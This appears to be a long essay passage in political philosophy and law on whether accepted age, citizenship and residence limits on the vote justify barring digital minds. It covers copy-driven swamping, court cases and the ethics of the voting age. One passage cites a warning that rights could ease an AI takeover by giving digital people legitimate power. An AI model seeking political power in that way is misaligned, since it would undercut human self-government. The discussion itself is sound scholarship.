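# Age, citizenship and residence limits on the vote as precedents for excluding digital minds

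## The argument from accepted limits on the vote

No democracy gives the franchise, the right to vote in public elections, to everyone. Children do not have it, foreigners usually lack it even after years of residence, and in some countries citizens lose it after long enough abroad. Rules like these are category limits, which withhold the vote from everyone in a class without examining individuals. A registrar checks a date of birth, a passport or an address, but does not ask whether a particular fifteen-year-old follows politics more closely than her parents. Few people think this makes the age limit bigoted.

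That tolerance bears on a newer question, which is whether digital minds should ever vote. A digital mind is a mind that runs on computers and has, or may have, interests that matter for its own sake. One kind would be an emulation, which engineers would make by reproducing the workings of a particular human brain in software. Other kinds might not closely resemble a human being. People dispute whether any existing system is a digital mind. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, do not think that today's systems are persons, but they think it may soon be possible to design some that are. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, suggests that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s. But Shiller counts systems by observable traits, such as stable goals, a coherent personality and an ability to learn, and leaves open whether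 they have experiences or any moral claim on us. The 95 per cent interval around the totals spans several orders of magnitude.

### Copying and one person, one vote

Software can be copied quickly and exactly wherever there is hardware to run it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that the number of digital minds could therefore grow exponentially, as long as they earn enough to pay for their hardware. Growth that would take humans several centuries could happen in a fraction of one lifetime. A copy also starts out fully grown, while a human baby takes nine months to produce and, in most countries, another eighteen years to reach voting age.

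One person, one vote gives voters equal weight, and it has always operated where nobody could manufacture voters. Suppose a state has 1,000,000 human voters and someone in it copies one digital mind 1,500,000 times. If each copy has one vote (not counting the original), the copies make up 60 per cent of an electorate of 2,500,000. If they all vote the same way, they win every majority vote, even if every human voter opposes them.

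In practice far fewer copies would be enough, because human voters are never unanimous. If H is the number of human voters and p is the share of them, less than half, who already prefer the copies' candidate, the copies change the result once their number exceeds (1 − 2p)H. With 1,000,000 human voters, 48 per cent of whom prefer that candidate, the threshold is 40,000 copies. A constitution that requires a two-thirds majority for important changes would protect 1,000,000 united human voters against 1,500,000 copies, but not against 2,000,000.

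The number of copies is a danger because copies of one mind are likely to vote alike. If the 1,500,000 copies instead split evenly between two candidates, the human majority would settle the election as it did before. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, point out that copying an AI whose goals make no reference to itself yields a population of agents with identical motives.

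"Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society" proposes that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, "we must either modify one ...". The paper offers this very tentatively, as it does all its propositions, but the conclusion is hard to fault if such mass production is possible. If every person has a vote and anyone may create persons to order, whoever can pay for the most copies will win elections.

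Several remedies are compatible with this claim. A state could license or cap copying and leave its voting rules alone, or it could change those rules, for example by making a creator share a single vote with the copies. The same difficulty would arise with human beings if they could copy themselves. Shulman and Bostrom remark that if people could spawn exact duplicates of themselves, one would expect constitutional changes to stop elections from being decided by who could afford the most "voting-clones".

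It is unclear what a registrar would count as one voter among digital minds. Electoral law has not had to settle this so far, because each human voter has a separate body. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) describes an imaginary AI with a humanlike mind that can divide and merge at will. If each part had a vote, the AI could gain votes by dividing shortly before polling day and merge again afterwards. Shiller gives a more ordinary example, in which one model on one cluster of processors holds conversations as a hundred different virtual friends. That might count as one voter or as a hundred.

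The danger is generally called swamping, which happens when newcomers whose number has grown quickly or been increased on purpose outvote the existing electorate. It worries even people who want digital minds to have legal protection. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets out a case for giving digital minds rights to hold property, make contracts and bring claims against humans who injure them, but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. The warning seems to apply to the vote at least as well as to any other right, though it is not specifically about voting.

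One response to swamping is the bar, a category limit that withholds the vote from every digital mind because it is digital. In the copying example, the bar reduces the copies' share from 60 per cent to zero. It would also deny the vote to an emulation that nobody had ever copied.

### The objection, and two principles of inclusion

The obvious objection to barring digital minds from voting is that it would again restrict the vote by kind. Earlier electorates excluded people because of poverty, sex or race, and existing voters often had a selfish reason to keep them out. The political philosopher Robert Goodin recalls one case in *Studies on the Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (ed. Bowman, 2022). Before Britain's Reform Act of 1832, a radical newspaper assured its readers that men who gained the vote would help others to gain it. Once middle-class voters had the vote, they began to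 defend institutions they had previously attacked. New votes dilute existing ones, and fear of dilution is a poor guide to who deserves a vote. Shulman and Bostrom themselves ask whether discriminating between humans and digital minds would be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy.

Most theorists of who belongs in an electorate start from one of two principles. The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The American political scientist Robert Dahl illustrated it with a friend in Latin America who suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in United States elections because American politics had such profound consequences for his country. The all-subjected principle holds that everyone bound by a state's laws should have a say in making them. Under this principle, Dahl's friend would have no claim to vote in United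 States elections while he stayed at home, but a foreigner who has settled in the United States would, since she must pay its taxes and can go to prison for breaking its laws.

Neither principle refers to what a mind runs on. Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg, also contributors to Bowman's collection, conclude that neither rules out AI voters as such. They add that an AI would first have to meet certain standards both as an agent and as a being that others can wrong, and that it is uncertain whether any ever will. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI, Emma, with a cognitive makeup like that of an ordinary adult. Legal, political and economic rules govern her circumstances, but she can neither vote nor own property. Her maker prevents her from forming political opinions because it fears annoying customers. If Emma met Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg's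 standards, she would have much the same complaint under the all-subjected principle as the settled foreigner.

The complaint may not depend on whether Emma can feel anything. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar use John Rawls's political idea of a person, on which anyone with the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good counts as a full and equal member of society. They argue that an AI without feelings could in principle have both capacities. But they reject simply giving such persons the same rights and responsibilities as humans, because they think artificial persons would differ too much from natural ones in personal identity, in what it takes for them to go on existing, and in their motives for cooperating with others. So one can accept that Emma is a person and still not know whether she should have the vote.

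If these principles count against the bar, they also count against the accepted limits. School budgets affect children, and the criminal law binds resident foreigners. Someone who thinks the all-subjected principle rules out the bar has to either explain why it does not also rule out a citizenship requirement or be ready to give up that requirement. Goodin reports that people faced with such arguments usually drop the principle and keep the electorate they have.

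### Two versions of the reply

Defenders of barring digital minds from voting can reply that democracies already exclude people by age, citizenship and residence, and that hardly anyone calls this racism. They can then ask why a line between humans and digital minds would be any worse. This reply has a weak version and a strong version, and it is easy to argue only for the weak one while claiming to have established the strong one.

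The weak version says only that some category limits are legitimate. The objection sometimes relies on the premise that a state may never withhold the vote from a whole class without looking at the individuals in it. Five-year-olds are enough to refute this premise, because a state may decline to register them without assessing each one. If the weak version is right, as it seems to be, the bar on digital minds is not illegitimate merely because it is a category limit.

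The weak version of the argument shows that some category limits on the vote are justified, but it does not show that a bar on digital minds is one of them. Property qualifications and the rules that kept women from voting were also category limits, and the weak version would defend those bad rules equally well.

In the strong version of the argument, barring digital minds from voting is legitimate because the bar resembles the accepted limits. This argument needs three premises: that the limits of age, citizenship and residence are legitimate; that certain features make them legitimate; and that the bar on digital minds has those features. Almost all of the difficulty lies in establishing the last two. The shared features must be the ones that justify the accepted limits, since any two rules have something in common.

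The features that justify the accepted limits may also differ from case to case. Perhaps children are excluded because they would vote badly, and foreigners because they have not joined the political community. If so, the limits share no single principle, and a defender of excluding digital minds would have to choose one precedent and show that digital minds match it. The defender could not justify the exclusion by combining children's poor judgement with foreigners' non-membership, because a given digital mind might have excellent judgement and have lived all its life under the state's laws.

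The first premise also has a gap. People can go for generations without questioning a rule, so their acceptance of a limit doesn't show that it is legitimate. The strong version therefore needs reasons for each limit, and court judgments are a natural place to look for them.

### Kramer and the missing argument

American courts treat the age, citizenship and residence limits as a group, citing a passage from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kramer v. Union Free School District* (1969). Kramer was an unmarried 31-year-old stockbroker who lived with his parents in a New York school district. He had voted in state and federal elections since 1959, but he could not vote for the local school board because New York limited that vote to people who owned or leased taxable property in the district, their spouses, and people with children in its public schools.

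The Court struck the rule down. Chief Justice Warren wrote that when a law gives the vote to some resident citizens of voting age and denies it to others, judges must ask whether the exclusion is necessary to promote a compelling state interest. New York said it wanted to limit the vote to people with a particular interest in the schools. The Court did not decide whether a state may ever do that, but held that the rule did it far too crudely. The rule shut out Kramer, who paid state and federal taxes and cared about the schools, but allowed an unemployed young man with no interest in them to vote if he rented a flat.

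Age, citizenship and residence limits did not have to pass this test because they were not at issue. Near the start of the opinion, Warren writes that the requirements that voters be citizens, residents and at least 21 "are not challenged", and that Kramer agrees states may impose reasonable requirements of this kind. Kramer met all three and had no reason to attack them. The majority cited two earlier decisions but never argued for the limits.

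The arguments come from Justice Stewart's dissent, which two colleagues joined. He thought that residents have a greater stake than outsiders in a state's elections and are generally better informed about its affairs, and that legislators could reasonably make a similar assumption that adults are more competent than minors. He admitted that both lines misclassify some people, since a commuter may have a great stake in the state where he works and some students under 21 know more about politics than many adults do, but he said that any line would produce such errors. Neither he nor any other justice gave a reason for the citizenship requirement.

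Stewart used these arguments to reason from accepted limits to a disputed one. He said, in effect, that age and residence rules are valid even though they are imprecise, and that New York's school rule should be valid too because it is no more imprecise. This is the strong version of the reply, applied to school boards instead of digital minds, and it did not persuade the majority. Stewart also listed literacy as an accepted limit, relying on a unanimous decision in which the Court had upheld a literacy test for voters in North Carolina. In 1969, someone defending the exclusion of digital minds could therefore have cited literacy as a fourth precedent, alongside age, citizenship and residence. Congress suspended literacy tests throughout the country in 1970, the year after *Kramer*.

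Later judges still relied on the paragraph. In *Cocanower v. Marston*, a federal case about Arizona's one-year residence requirement, the court quoted it as something that *Kramer* had "clearly noted", including the words that show Kramer himself had conceded the point. The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Hill v. Stone* (1975). Voters in Fort Worth, Texas, had approved bonds for a new library, but the bonds failed because people who had listed property for taxation, whose ballots went into a separate box, had voted against them. Ruling for the side that had lost the bond vote, Justice Marshall wrote that *Kramer* had held that restrictions "other than residence, age, and citizenship" must promote a compelling state interest. This made exceptions to a constitutional test out of three restrictions that the Court had set aside six years earlier because nobody disputed them.

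So the grouping is good law, but it does not support the second premise of the strong version, because it does not identify any feature that the three limits share. It may even weaken the case for the bar, since *Hill* exempts three grounds and being digital is not among them. If a legislature made digital minds citizens and then denied the vote to those who met the age and residence rules, its lawyers would presumably have to show a compelling interest that nothing less than the bar would serve. If digital minds never became citizens, the citizenship exemption would apply and the lawyers would not have to show this.

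### What a person is and what a vote would do

In *What's So Funny about Voting Rights for Children?*, Weinstock sorts the many reasons given outside the courts for limiting the vote into two kinds. A categorial reason excludes people for the kind of person they are, while a consequentialist reason excludes them for the harm that would follow if they voted. One can tell the two apart by imagining that the harm is absent. If the votes of resident foreigners turned out to make elections better, by whatever measure one likes, someone who excludes foreigners on the ground that a people should govern itself would still exclude them, so that reason is categorial. Weinstock also classes the exclusion of prisoners and of citizens living abroad as categorial.

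Weinstock places children in the other category. They are already citizens, and the usual case against their voting is that they do not yet have the cognitive abilities to vote well enough, so letting them vote would be bad for everyone. The one apparent exception he finds is the philosopher Carl Cohen's argument that giving children the vote is a logical mistake, because the right presupposes capacities that they lack. Weinstock answers that those capacities could matter only because of what would happen if people without them voted. If he is right, the case for excluding children, unlike the case for excluding foreigners, depends on the facts. It holds only where there is a harm that the state can avoid only by excluding children altogether.

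The terms "category limit" and "categorial reason" are easy to confuse. A category limit is a kind of rule, and it can be adopted for a categorial reason or a consequentialist one. The voting age is a category limit with a consequentialist reason, while the usual reason for the citizenship requirement, also a category limit, is categorial. The bar on voting by digital minds is a category limit by definition, but that doesn't settle which kind of reason its defenders have.

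Most defenders of excluding digital minds would probably begin with swamping, in which copied minds outvote humans. Because swamping is a harm, their nearest precedent is the voting age, and they take on the same burden of proof. They must show that nothing short of the bar would prevent the harm, although Bostrom and Shulman have already named regulating copying as an alternative. They must also justify applying the bar where the harm is absent. One uncopied emulation among 1,000,000 human voters, for example, would hold less than a millionth of the vote.

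Other defenders might say that digital minds, however few they are and however well they would vote, are not members of the self-governing people. This argument uses citizenship as its precedent and does not depend on forecasts about copying. But its defenders have to explain why running on a computer puts a mind outside the people, and the original objection was already directed at the answer "because it is digital".

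## The minimum voting age

If the case against letting children vote depends on what children can do, a government that defends its voting age ought to be able to produce evidence of it. Campaigners in New Zealand took their government to court on this point and won.

### Make It 16 v Attorney-General

New Zealanders can vote at 18. Make It 16, a group that wants to lower the age to 16, asked the courts to declare that the present limit breaches the country's Bill of Rights, an ordinary statute of 1990. The statute protects people from age discrimination only once they turn 16, so a 15-year-old could not make the same complaint. The High Court rejected the group's case. The Court of Appeal accepted its argument but declined to make a declaration because the question was so political. The Supreme Court granted the declaration in *Make It 16 Incorporated v Attorney-General* (2022).

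The Bill of Rights permits reasonable limits on its rights if the state can justify them. Courts ask whether the objective of a limit is important enough, and then whether the means are proportionate to it. The High Court had described the objective of the voting age as letting all qualified adults vote, as opposed to children. The Supreme Court thought this too broad. In the majority's view, the objective was an electorate of sufficient maturity or competence, and the government had to show why that called for a minimum age of 18 instead of 16 or 17.

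The Attorney-General did not try to show this. He argued that 18 lay within a range of reasonable ages, that most countries use it, and that at 18 New Zealanders leave their parents' guardianship, can bind themselves by contract and become liable for jury service. Following a Canadian ruling on prisoners' votes, the majority answered that a legislature may not simply choose from a range of acceptable options when a core democratic right is at stake. The evidence in the case was also against him. Jan Eichhorn of the University of Edinburgh, an expert for Make It 16, saw little to support the law's use of 18 as a proxy, or stand-in, for competence, which is hard to test person by person.

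Four of the five judges applied this reasoning to both parliamentary and local elections. The fifth, Justice Kós, agreed only about local ones. According to the Supreme Court of New Zealand's press summary, he gave priority to another section of the Bill of Rights, which guarantees citizens of 18 and over a vote for Parliament. The majority read that guarantee as a minimum, so Parliament could lower the voting age without breaching it but could not raise the age.

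The New Zealand court did not hold that 16-year-olds have a right to vote, and it left open that a government might justify 18 later with better evidence. Twenty years earlier, in *Fitzgerald v Alberta* (2002), a Canadian court had reached the opposite result in a case brought by two 16-year-olds. That court inferred the same objective, a mature and informed electorate, and accepted 18 as a proportionate way to get one, partly because most people have finished high-school social studies by then. The New Zealand judges distinguished the case because Canadian law names no age at which protection from age discrimination begins, and because the Alberta court had not seen contrary evidence about how adolescents reason.

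One of the government's main arguments was that the age limit is widely accepted. That argument failed, which is awkward for anyone who argues from accepted limits. The majority accepted that a limit already recognised by international agreements or the common law may need little or no evidence. A government doesn't need a study to justify keeping infants off the register, for example. But the fact that most countries have the same limit was not enough to justify excluding people close to the voting age, who may well be competent.

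Such a declaration does not change the law, but the government must respond to it and Parliament must debate it. Changing the age for general elections requires the votes of 75 per cent of New Zealand's Parliament or a majority in a referendum. In March 2023 the prime minister, Chris Hipkins, dropped a planned bill because he did not have the 75 per cent (Free Malaysia Today, *NZ govt holds off on bill to lower voting age*, 2023). Local elections have no such rule, and a parliamentary committee recommended a voting age of 16 for them, according to New Zealand Legislation, the official statute site. The government introduced a bill to do this and then lost office. In January 2024 the new coalition withdrew its support, and its minister said that ratepayers expected councils to stick to their core business (RNZ, *Government formally withdraws bill to lower voting age in council elections*,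 2024). New Zealanders still had to be 18 to enrol in August 2026, according to a newspaper column quoted in Farrar's *Bill of Rights Act says voting rights for citizens only* (2026).

The majority had foreseen part of this difficulty. It made a declaration partly because people under 18 are a minority with few effective ways to press their claim. They cannot vote for the politicians who decide whether they may vote. Any digital minds legally barred from voting would be in the same position.

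### Britain's move to 16

Britain is lowering the voting age by statute, without any court requiring it. The government introduced its Representation of the People Bill in February 2026. According to the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Votes at 16* (2026), the Bill would set the voting age at 16 for all UK elections and let people register from 14. Scotland and Wales already allow 16-year-olds to vote for their own parliaments. Stephen Morgan MP's *Portsmouth’s 16- & 17-year-olds a step closer to voting* (2026) records his vote for the Bill at its third reading in the House of Commons at the start of September 2026. The House of Lords was still examining the Bill line by line that autumn, so the voting age for Westminster elections remained 18.

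The ministry's two main reasons are that government decisions will affect young people throughout their lives, and that people who start voting early are more likely to keep voting. The paper promises more teaching about democracy and government, but does not argue that 16-year-olds already reason well enough to vote. The first reason is the all-affected principle in ordinary language, and would equally support votes at twelve. In the Lords, Baroness Coffey and Baroness Fox proposed an amendment to replace 16 with 17, to find out why the government had chosen 16. The UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) includes it with others that would keep the age at 18 or require a referendum. The minister, Baroness Taylor, said in the debate that the government believed 16 was the right age and that it would bring Westminster into line with Scotland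 and Wales.

Opponents also said that Labour expected to gain from the new votes. *UK Government accused of gerrymandering over plans to lower voting age* (Llewelyn) reports that one Conservative peer called the Bill "gerrymandering the franchise". Baroness Taylor replied that the same critics were predicting gains for Reform and the Greens, and that they could not have it both ways. Nobody knows how the new voters will vote, but their number is roughly known. The same Conservative peer put it at 1.7 million, while *Will lowering the voting age change Britain's political landscape?* (O'Grady, 2026) gives 1.3 million in an electorate of about 47 million. On either figure, the electorate would grow by less than 4 per cent.

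Even giving every child the vote would add a number of voters that anyone can look up. Biddulph, Shuckburgh and Pearse (2026), who support this change in *Suffrage and Political Equality*, put people under 18 at a fifth of the population of England and Wales. Giving them all the vote would enlarge the electorate by about a quarter if every adult already had it. In the copying example, the electorate grows by 150 per cent, which nobody could have predicted from the birth records of sixteen years before.

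### Age as a proxy for competence

Most philosophers who defend the voting age concede that it wrongs some people. Cook (2013), in *Against a Minimum Voting Age*, lists their reasons for finding this acceptable. If individuals were tested instead, officials could corrupt the test. Failing it would also hurt people's self-esteem in a way that being too young to vote does not. The exclusion is temporary for everyone who lives long enough to reach voting age. A date of birth is also public and hard to dispute, unlike a judgement about someone's maturity.

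These reasons support a proxy only if it tracks what it stands for. In the study that carried the most weight in *Make It 16*, Grace Icenogle and colleagues (2019) tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in eleven countries. They measured cognitive capacity, which underlies logical thinking, and psychosocial maturity, which is roughly self-restraint in emotional, exciting or risky situations. Cognitive capacity reached adult levels at about 16, and psychosocial maturity only after 18. New Zealand's Children's Commissioner, whose report the Supreme Court of New Zealand quoted, said that people have time to deliberate when they vote but often make decisions about alcohol and driving in the heat of the moment. If that is right, 16 is a sensible minimum age for voting, and 18 or later is sensible for drinking or driving.

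The study is limited as evidence about elections because it compared people of different ages at one time instead of following the same people as they grew, and its participants were not asked to choose between parties. Voting is also probably not always a calm decision, since campaigns spend a lot of money to make it emotional.

Austria gives more direct evidence, because it lowered its national voting age to 16 in 2007. *Voting at 16*, by Markus Wagner, David Johann and Sylvia Kritzinger (2012), used a survey of 805 Austrians aged 16 to 25, including 263 aged 16 or 17, from the weeks before the 2009 European election. The under-18s were less likely than older people to say they would vote, but lower ability or motivation did not explain the gap. Their political positions matched those of the parties they intended to choose about as well as older voters' did.

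This is a reasonable measure of whether people can find the party that suits them, but not of whether their views are wise, which nobody measures in adults either. With 263 respondents, the margin of error on a simple percentage is about six points either way, so the survey could have missed a modest difference. Tak Wing Chan and Matthew Clayton (2006) had drawn the opposite conclusion from British surveys, because 16- and 17-year-olds were less interested in politics and knew less about it than older people. But those teenagers could not vote, so they had less reason to follow politics than their Austrian counterparts. More recently, Eichhorn and Christine Huebner found that people in Scotland who could first vote at 16 still turned out at higher rates in their twenties than people who had to wait until 18. That finding is relevant to the British government's second reason but provides little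 evidence about competence.

Biddulph and colleagues argue against any competence standard for voting, because nobody has agreed on what a person needs in order to vote responsibly. Many children could meet a standard that required only a rough comparison of two leaders, while most adults would fail one that required a grasp of whole legislative programmes. Biddulph and colleagues cite a poll in which 35 per cent of British adults could not identify their own MP. This is a serious objection to a voting age of 18, but a much weaker one to a lower age, because any standard, however generous, excludes two-year-olds.

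In *A Life Plan Principle of Voting Rights*, Angell (2019) imagines Louise, a four-year-old who wants to drive a car and earn the money to buy one. The law forbids both, so the all-affected and all-subjected principles would each give her a vote. Theorists who hold those principles usually add that a voter must be competent, but Angell thinks this requirement is ad hoc and follows from neither principle. He proposes instead that people should have a vote if a state's decisions will actually affect the central life plans they have chosen for themselves, or will stop them from forming or revising such plans. On his account, Louise has no vote because she does not yet have plans of that kind.

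### Cook's registration procedure

Cook accepts that a state may demand competence from its voters but rejects age limits as the way to secure it. Any full account of political maturity will be open to reasonable dispute, because it ranks citizens by somebody's idea of good political judgement. Maturity is also vague, with no particular day on which it begins. This second objection seems weaker, because laws often set precise limits on vague things, such as driving too fast, and a slightly arbitrary line can be better than none.

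Cook's alternative is a procedure with no age limit. A prospective voter goes to a registration office voluntarily and alone, writes down a name, address and date of birth, and signs to accept the rules of the ballot. On polling day, the voter fills in the paper in a private booth. A child who can do all this has shown enough literacy and independence to vote. Cook answers the worry about self-esteem by saying that most children who cannot do it will be unaware of having failed anything. He compares the procedure to advertising a job only in the language the job requires. Given the history of literacy tests, he would allow it only where everyone has had a fair chance to learn to read.

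A six-year-old might be able to fill in the form but know nothing about the election. Cook responds with Condorcet's jury theorem. If a question has a right answer, each voter is slightly more likely than not to find it, and voters make mistakes independently, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. With 1,000,000 voters who are each right 50.1 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 97.7 per cent of the time. Random votes mostly cancel out, and when there are several wrong answers, mistaken votes tend to scatter among them. So children could practise voting without much harm to the result.

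The weak point is the independence of children's votes. Children in the same household hear the same opinions, and so, to some extent, do children in the same school or region. A private booth stops a parent from watching a child vote, but it doesn't change the views the child already holds. Cook grants that some manipulation would survive, and thinks private booths and solitary registration are as much as a state can reasonably do. Biddulph and colleagues add that adults also get their opinions from other people, which is fair, although a six-year-old has fewer people to get them from.

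### The same years of every life

Another defence of the voting age, which does not depend on exactly when people become competent, is that the exclusion is temporary and applies to everyone. Race and sex usually last a lifetime, so excluding people by race or sex gives them less political power than others over their whole lives. But a 17-year-old who is excluded today can vote next year, and a 40-year-old who votes today was once excluded too. If equality is about whole lives rather than single moments, the voting age may treat everyone alike. It also gives every child a path to the vote that requires only growing up.

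This defence fails for people who die young. A girl who dies at twelve never gets a vote. Someone who dies at 30 could vote for 12 years, or 40 per cent of their life, while someone who dies at 90 could vote for 72 years, or 80 per cent. Even the wait for a first vote is only roughly the same for everyone who reaches 18, because nobody can vote until there is an election. In its formal response to the declaration, the New Zealand Government noted that with elections every three years, some people are almost 21 before they can first vote.

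A defender can reply that the rule treated the girl like everyone else. She had the same prospect of reaching voting age until an illness took it away. Early death is also rare in rich countries, where fewer than one child in a hundred dies before 18. This seems a good answer to the charge that the rule singles her out. But the defence depends on equal prospects rather than equal lives, and some people lack the prospect. A 16-year-old with a terminal illness may know that she will never vote, and no state makes an exception for her.

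Equality over whole lives could not by itself justify a minimum voting age. If a state took the vote from everyone between 40 and 58, nearly everyone would be excluded for the same years of life, but the limit would still be unacceptable because there is no reason to exclude people in middle age. Equality over whole lives makes a temporary exclusion less unfair once there is an independent reason for it, which for children is competence.

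### Parents as representatives

Children under 18 have some influence on elections through their parents, who can vote. Cook distinguishes between belonging to the people whose interests count and being one of those who decide. On this view, children already belong to the people, and adults are supposed to consider children's interests when they vote. Joshua Kleinfeld and Stephen Sachs, two American law professors, think this leaves too much to goodwill. In *Give Parents the Vote* (2025), they propose that parents cast an extra proxy ballot for each child, and that court-appointed guardians do the same for people who cannot vote because of mental incapacity. Children make up 23 per cent of American citizens and are included in the population count when states draw electoral districts, but they cannot vote. Parents already make decisions about their children's schooling and medical care, so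 Kleinfeld and Sachs would trust them with this one too. They believe any American state could adopt the change through its own law.

If parents cast their children's votes, nobody could tell whether they were voting for the child or for themselves. A mother of three would hold four ballots and could use them all for herself. When parents neglect a child's health, a doctor may notice and a court may step in, but a secret ballot would hide any misuse of the child's vote. Kleinfeld and Sachs could answer that parents who vote selfishly still tend to want good schools, and that children now get even less. That may well be true of parents' incentives, but accepting this defence means giving up the idea that each ballot expresses one citizen's judgement. People without children would reasonably ask why their judgement should count for a quarter as much as that mother's.

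Representation by somebody close to you also has a bad record. In 1820, James Mill thought that women and children could do without votes because the interests of their fathers or husbands included theirs. He was wrong about women. The argument looks better for children partly because every voter has been a child and many are raising one, but no human voter has been a digital mind.

For a digital mind, the nearest thing to a parent would often be the company that made or runs it. It would be strange to give the ballot of Emma, the hypothetical AI, to the maker that stops her from forming political opinions. A maker could also collect far more proxy votes than a parent, who is limited by the many years and great deal of money it takes to raise a child. If whoever made the copies in the copying example voted on their behalf, one person or firm would cast 1,500,000 ballots.

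### Exclusion for life

Some adults never get the vote, or lose it permanently, because the law considers them mentally incapable. Like the voting age, this exclusion is based on competence, but the people it affects can't expect to outgrow it, and European courts have scrutinized it much more closely than they scrutinize the voting age.

In 2005 a Hungarian court placed Alajos Kiss, who had manic depression, under partial guardianship. Hungary's constitution then barred everyone under guardianship, partial or total, from voting, so he could not vote in the 2006 general election. In *Alajos Kiss v. Hungary* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may want voters who can judge the consequences of their decisions. But it found that Hungary had violated Kiss's right to vote, because he lost the vote automatically for having a disability that required partial guardianship,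 and no judge had considered whether he was fit to vote. The Court thought it questionable to treat everyone with a mental disability as a single class, and it gave Hungary less latitude than usual because such people have suffered considerable discrimination in the past.

In January 2019 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a similar law, which denied the vote to anyone for whom a court had appointed a custodian in all matters. The law had excluded about 81,000 people from the 2013 federal election. The judges said that a legislature may generalise rather than test each person, and may exclude people who cannot take a sufficient part in the exchange of views between citizens and the state. They rejected this law because it treated people with the same impairment differently. Someone whose relative managed his affairs under a power of attorney needed no custodian, and so kept the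 vote.

*Strøbye and Rosenlind v. Denmark* (2021) went the other way. Danish courts had deprived two men of their legal capacity, so they could not vote in the 2015 general election. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation. A Danish judge had examined each man's situation, Danish law allowed the measure only where milder ones would not be enough, and it affected fewer than 2,000 people. Of the three cases, this one is the most useful to somebody who wants to exclude by category, because the Danish judges had asked whether the men could manage their own affairs, not whether they were capable of voting, and the Court accepted the first test in place of the second. Still, the judges had assessed each man individually, and a Danish court could later restore his capacity.

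The bar on digital minds would last at least as long as these exclusions, but would involve no finding about any individual. If its defenders gave incompetence as the reason, the Hungarian and German judgments would count against them and the Danish one would help very little. They can fairly answer that these courts were protecting human beings with a history of mistreatment, and that swamping is a different reason from incompetence, but their case would then no longer rest on competence.

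### A digital mind that is competent on its first day

Competence is an awkward reason for excluding some digital minds. An emulation of a 40-year-old woman who has voted for two decades would presumably remember the elections and the arguments. If she could pass a test of political judgement on the day of the scan, the emulation could pass it on the day it first ran. An emulation with life plans of its own would also seem to qualify at once on Angell's principle. Other kinds of digital mind might or might not be competent, and a state could want a way to tell.

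Cook's procedure would not help much in assessing digital minds. If it works for children, that is because a human being who can fill in and sign a form has usually picked up many other abilities. Software can fill in a form without having any of them. Voting in a private booth would not show that a digital mind was independent either, because its maker could have fixed its vote while building it.

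Even if digital minds are competent and judge for themselves, copying them breaks the jury theorem's assumption that voters err independently, because copies that think alike make the same mistakes. In the earlier calculation, 1,000,000 humans who were each right 50.1 per cent of the time reached the right result together 97.7 per cent of the time. Suppose they are joined by 1,500,000 copies of a mind that is right 60 per cent of the time, and the copies all vote the same way. The copies then decide every election, so the electorate is right only 60 per cent of the time, even though each new voter is more competent than the humans. Neither a voting age nor a test of individuals would catch this, because nothing is wrong with any single copy.

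The second difference from childhood is that the bar on digital minds never lapses. A child waits at most a few years past her eighteenth birthday for an election, but a digital mind could run for a century, obey the law throughout and be no closer to a vote. The voting age is easier to accept because it treats people equally over their whole lives. This reasoning doesn't support the bar, under which humans could vote for most of their lives and digital minds never could.

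A defender who wants to stay close to the precedent might replace the bar with an 18-year waiting period for everybody, human or digital. The effect depends on when the period starts. Suppose first that each copy's age runs from the moment of copying, and that the human electorate stays at 1,000,000. The copies have no votes for the first 18 years. In year 18 all 1,500,000 qualify together, and their share of the electorate goes from 0 to 60 per cent. Human voters could match them only by increasing to 1,500,000 in the meantime, which would take growth of about 2.3 per cent a year, well above the rate in most rich countries.

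If the law instead counts age from the original's first run, a copy inherits the age of the mind it came from, and a copy of an 18-year-old mind can vote at once. The owner of one such mind could make 1,500,000 copies the week before registration closed, and the waiting period would have no effect. The law would also have to specify whether an emulation of a 40-year-old is 40 or newborn.

A minimum age would work poorly for digital minds whether it measured calendar time or experience. If hardware could run a mind a hundred times faster than a human brain, the mind would live through 18 years in about 66 days. If the rule counted calendar time, an owner could make copies, leave them switched off, and start them up 18 years later. Age is a convenient proxy in humans partly because the years since birth and the years of experience are nearly the same number, but in software the two can be completely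 different.

The wait might still do some good if the copies led separate lives and came to disagree. If human voters were unanimous, the copies would outvote them only if more than five sixths of the copies took the other side. But if humans split 52 to 48, just over 51.3 per cent of the copies could overturn the result by favouring the other side. To prevent that, eighteen years apart would have to leave the copies very nearly as divided as the humans. A long wait would at least give existing voters time to see what was coming and pass a law on copying, if they could agree on one by then.

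## Citizenship as a condition of voting

Most democracies require foreigners to become citizens before they can vote, and the state sets the terms for becoming one. A foreigner can therefore live in a country for fifty years without getting the vote, whereas a citizen's child gets it by growing up. Courts have mostly examined this requirement when a local government tried to drop it, as in Germany and New York.

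### The German rulings of 1990

Between 1961 and 1973 West Germany recruited "guest workers", mostly from Mediterranean countries, and expected them to go home. Neuman (1992), in *We are the People*, describes how most stayed and their families joined them. German nationality depended on parentage, so their children were foreigners even if they had never lived anywhere else. Officials had discretion over naturalisation and discouraged ordinary guest-worker families from applying. By the end of 1988 foreigners made up 7.3 per cent of the country's population and about a quarter of Frankfurt's.

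In February 1989 two West German states gave some foreign residents a local vote. Schleswig-Holstein gave it to nationals of six European countries that were thought to let resident Germans vote locally, provided they had lived in Germany for five years. Hamburg gave it to foreigners of every nationality after eight years, but only in elections to its borough assemblies. A group of 224 conservative members of the federal parliament challenged both laws, and on 31 October 1990 the Federal Constitutional Court unanimously struck them down. The rulings also ruled out local votes for foreigners in the former East Germany, which had introduced them in 1989 and had joined the Federal Republic four weeks before the rulings.

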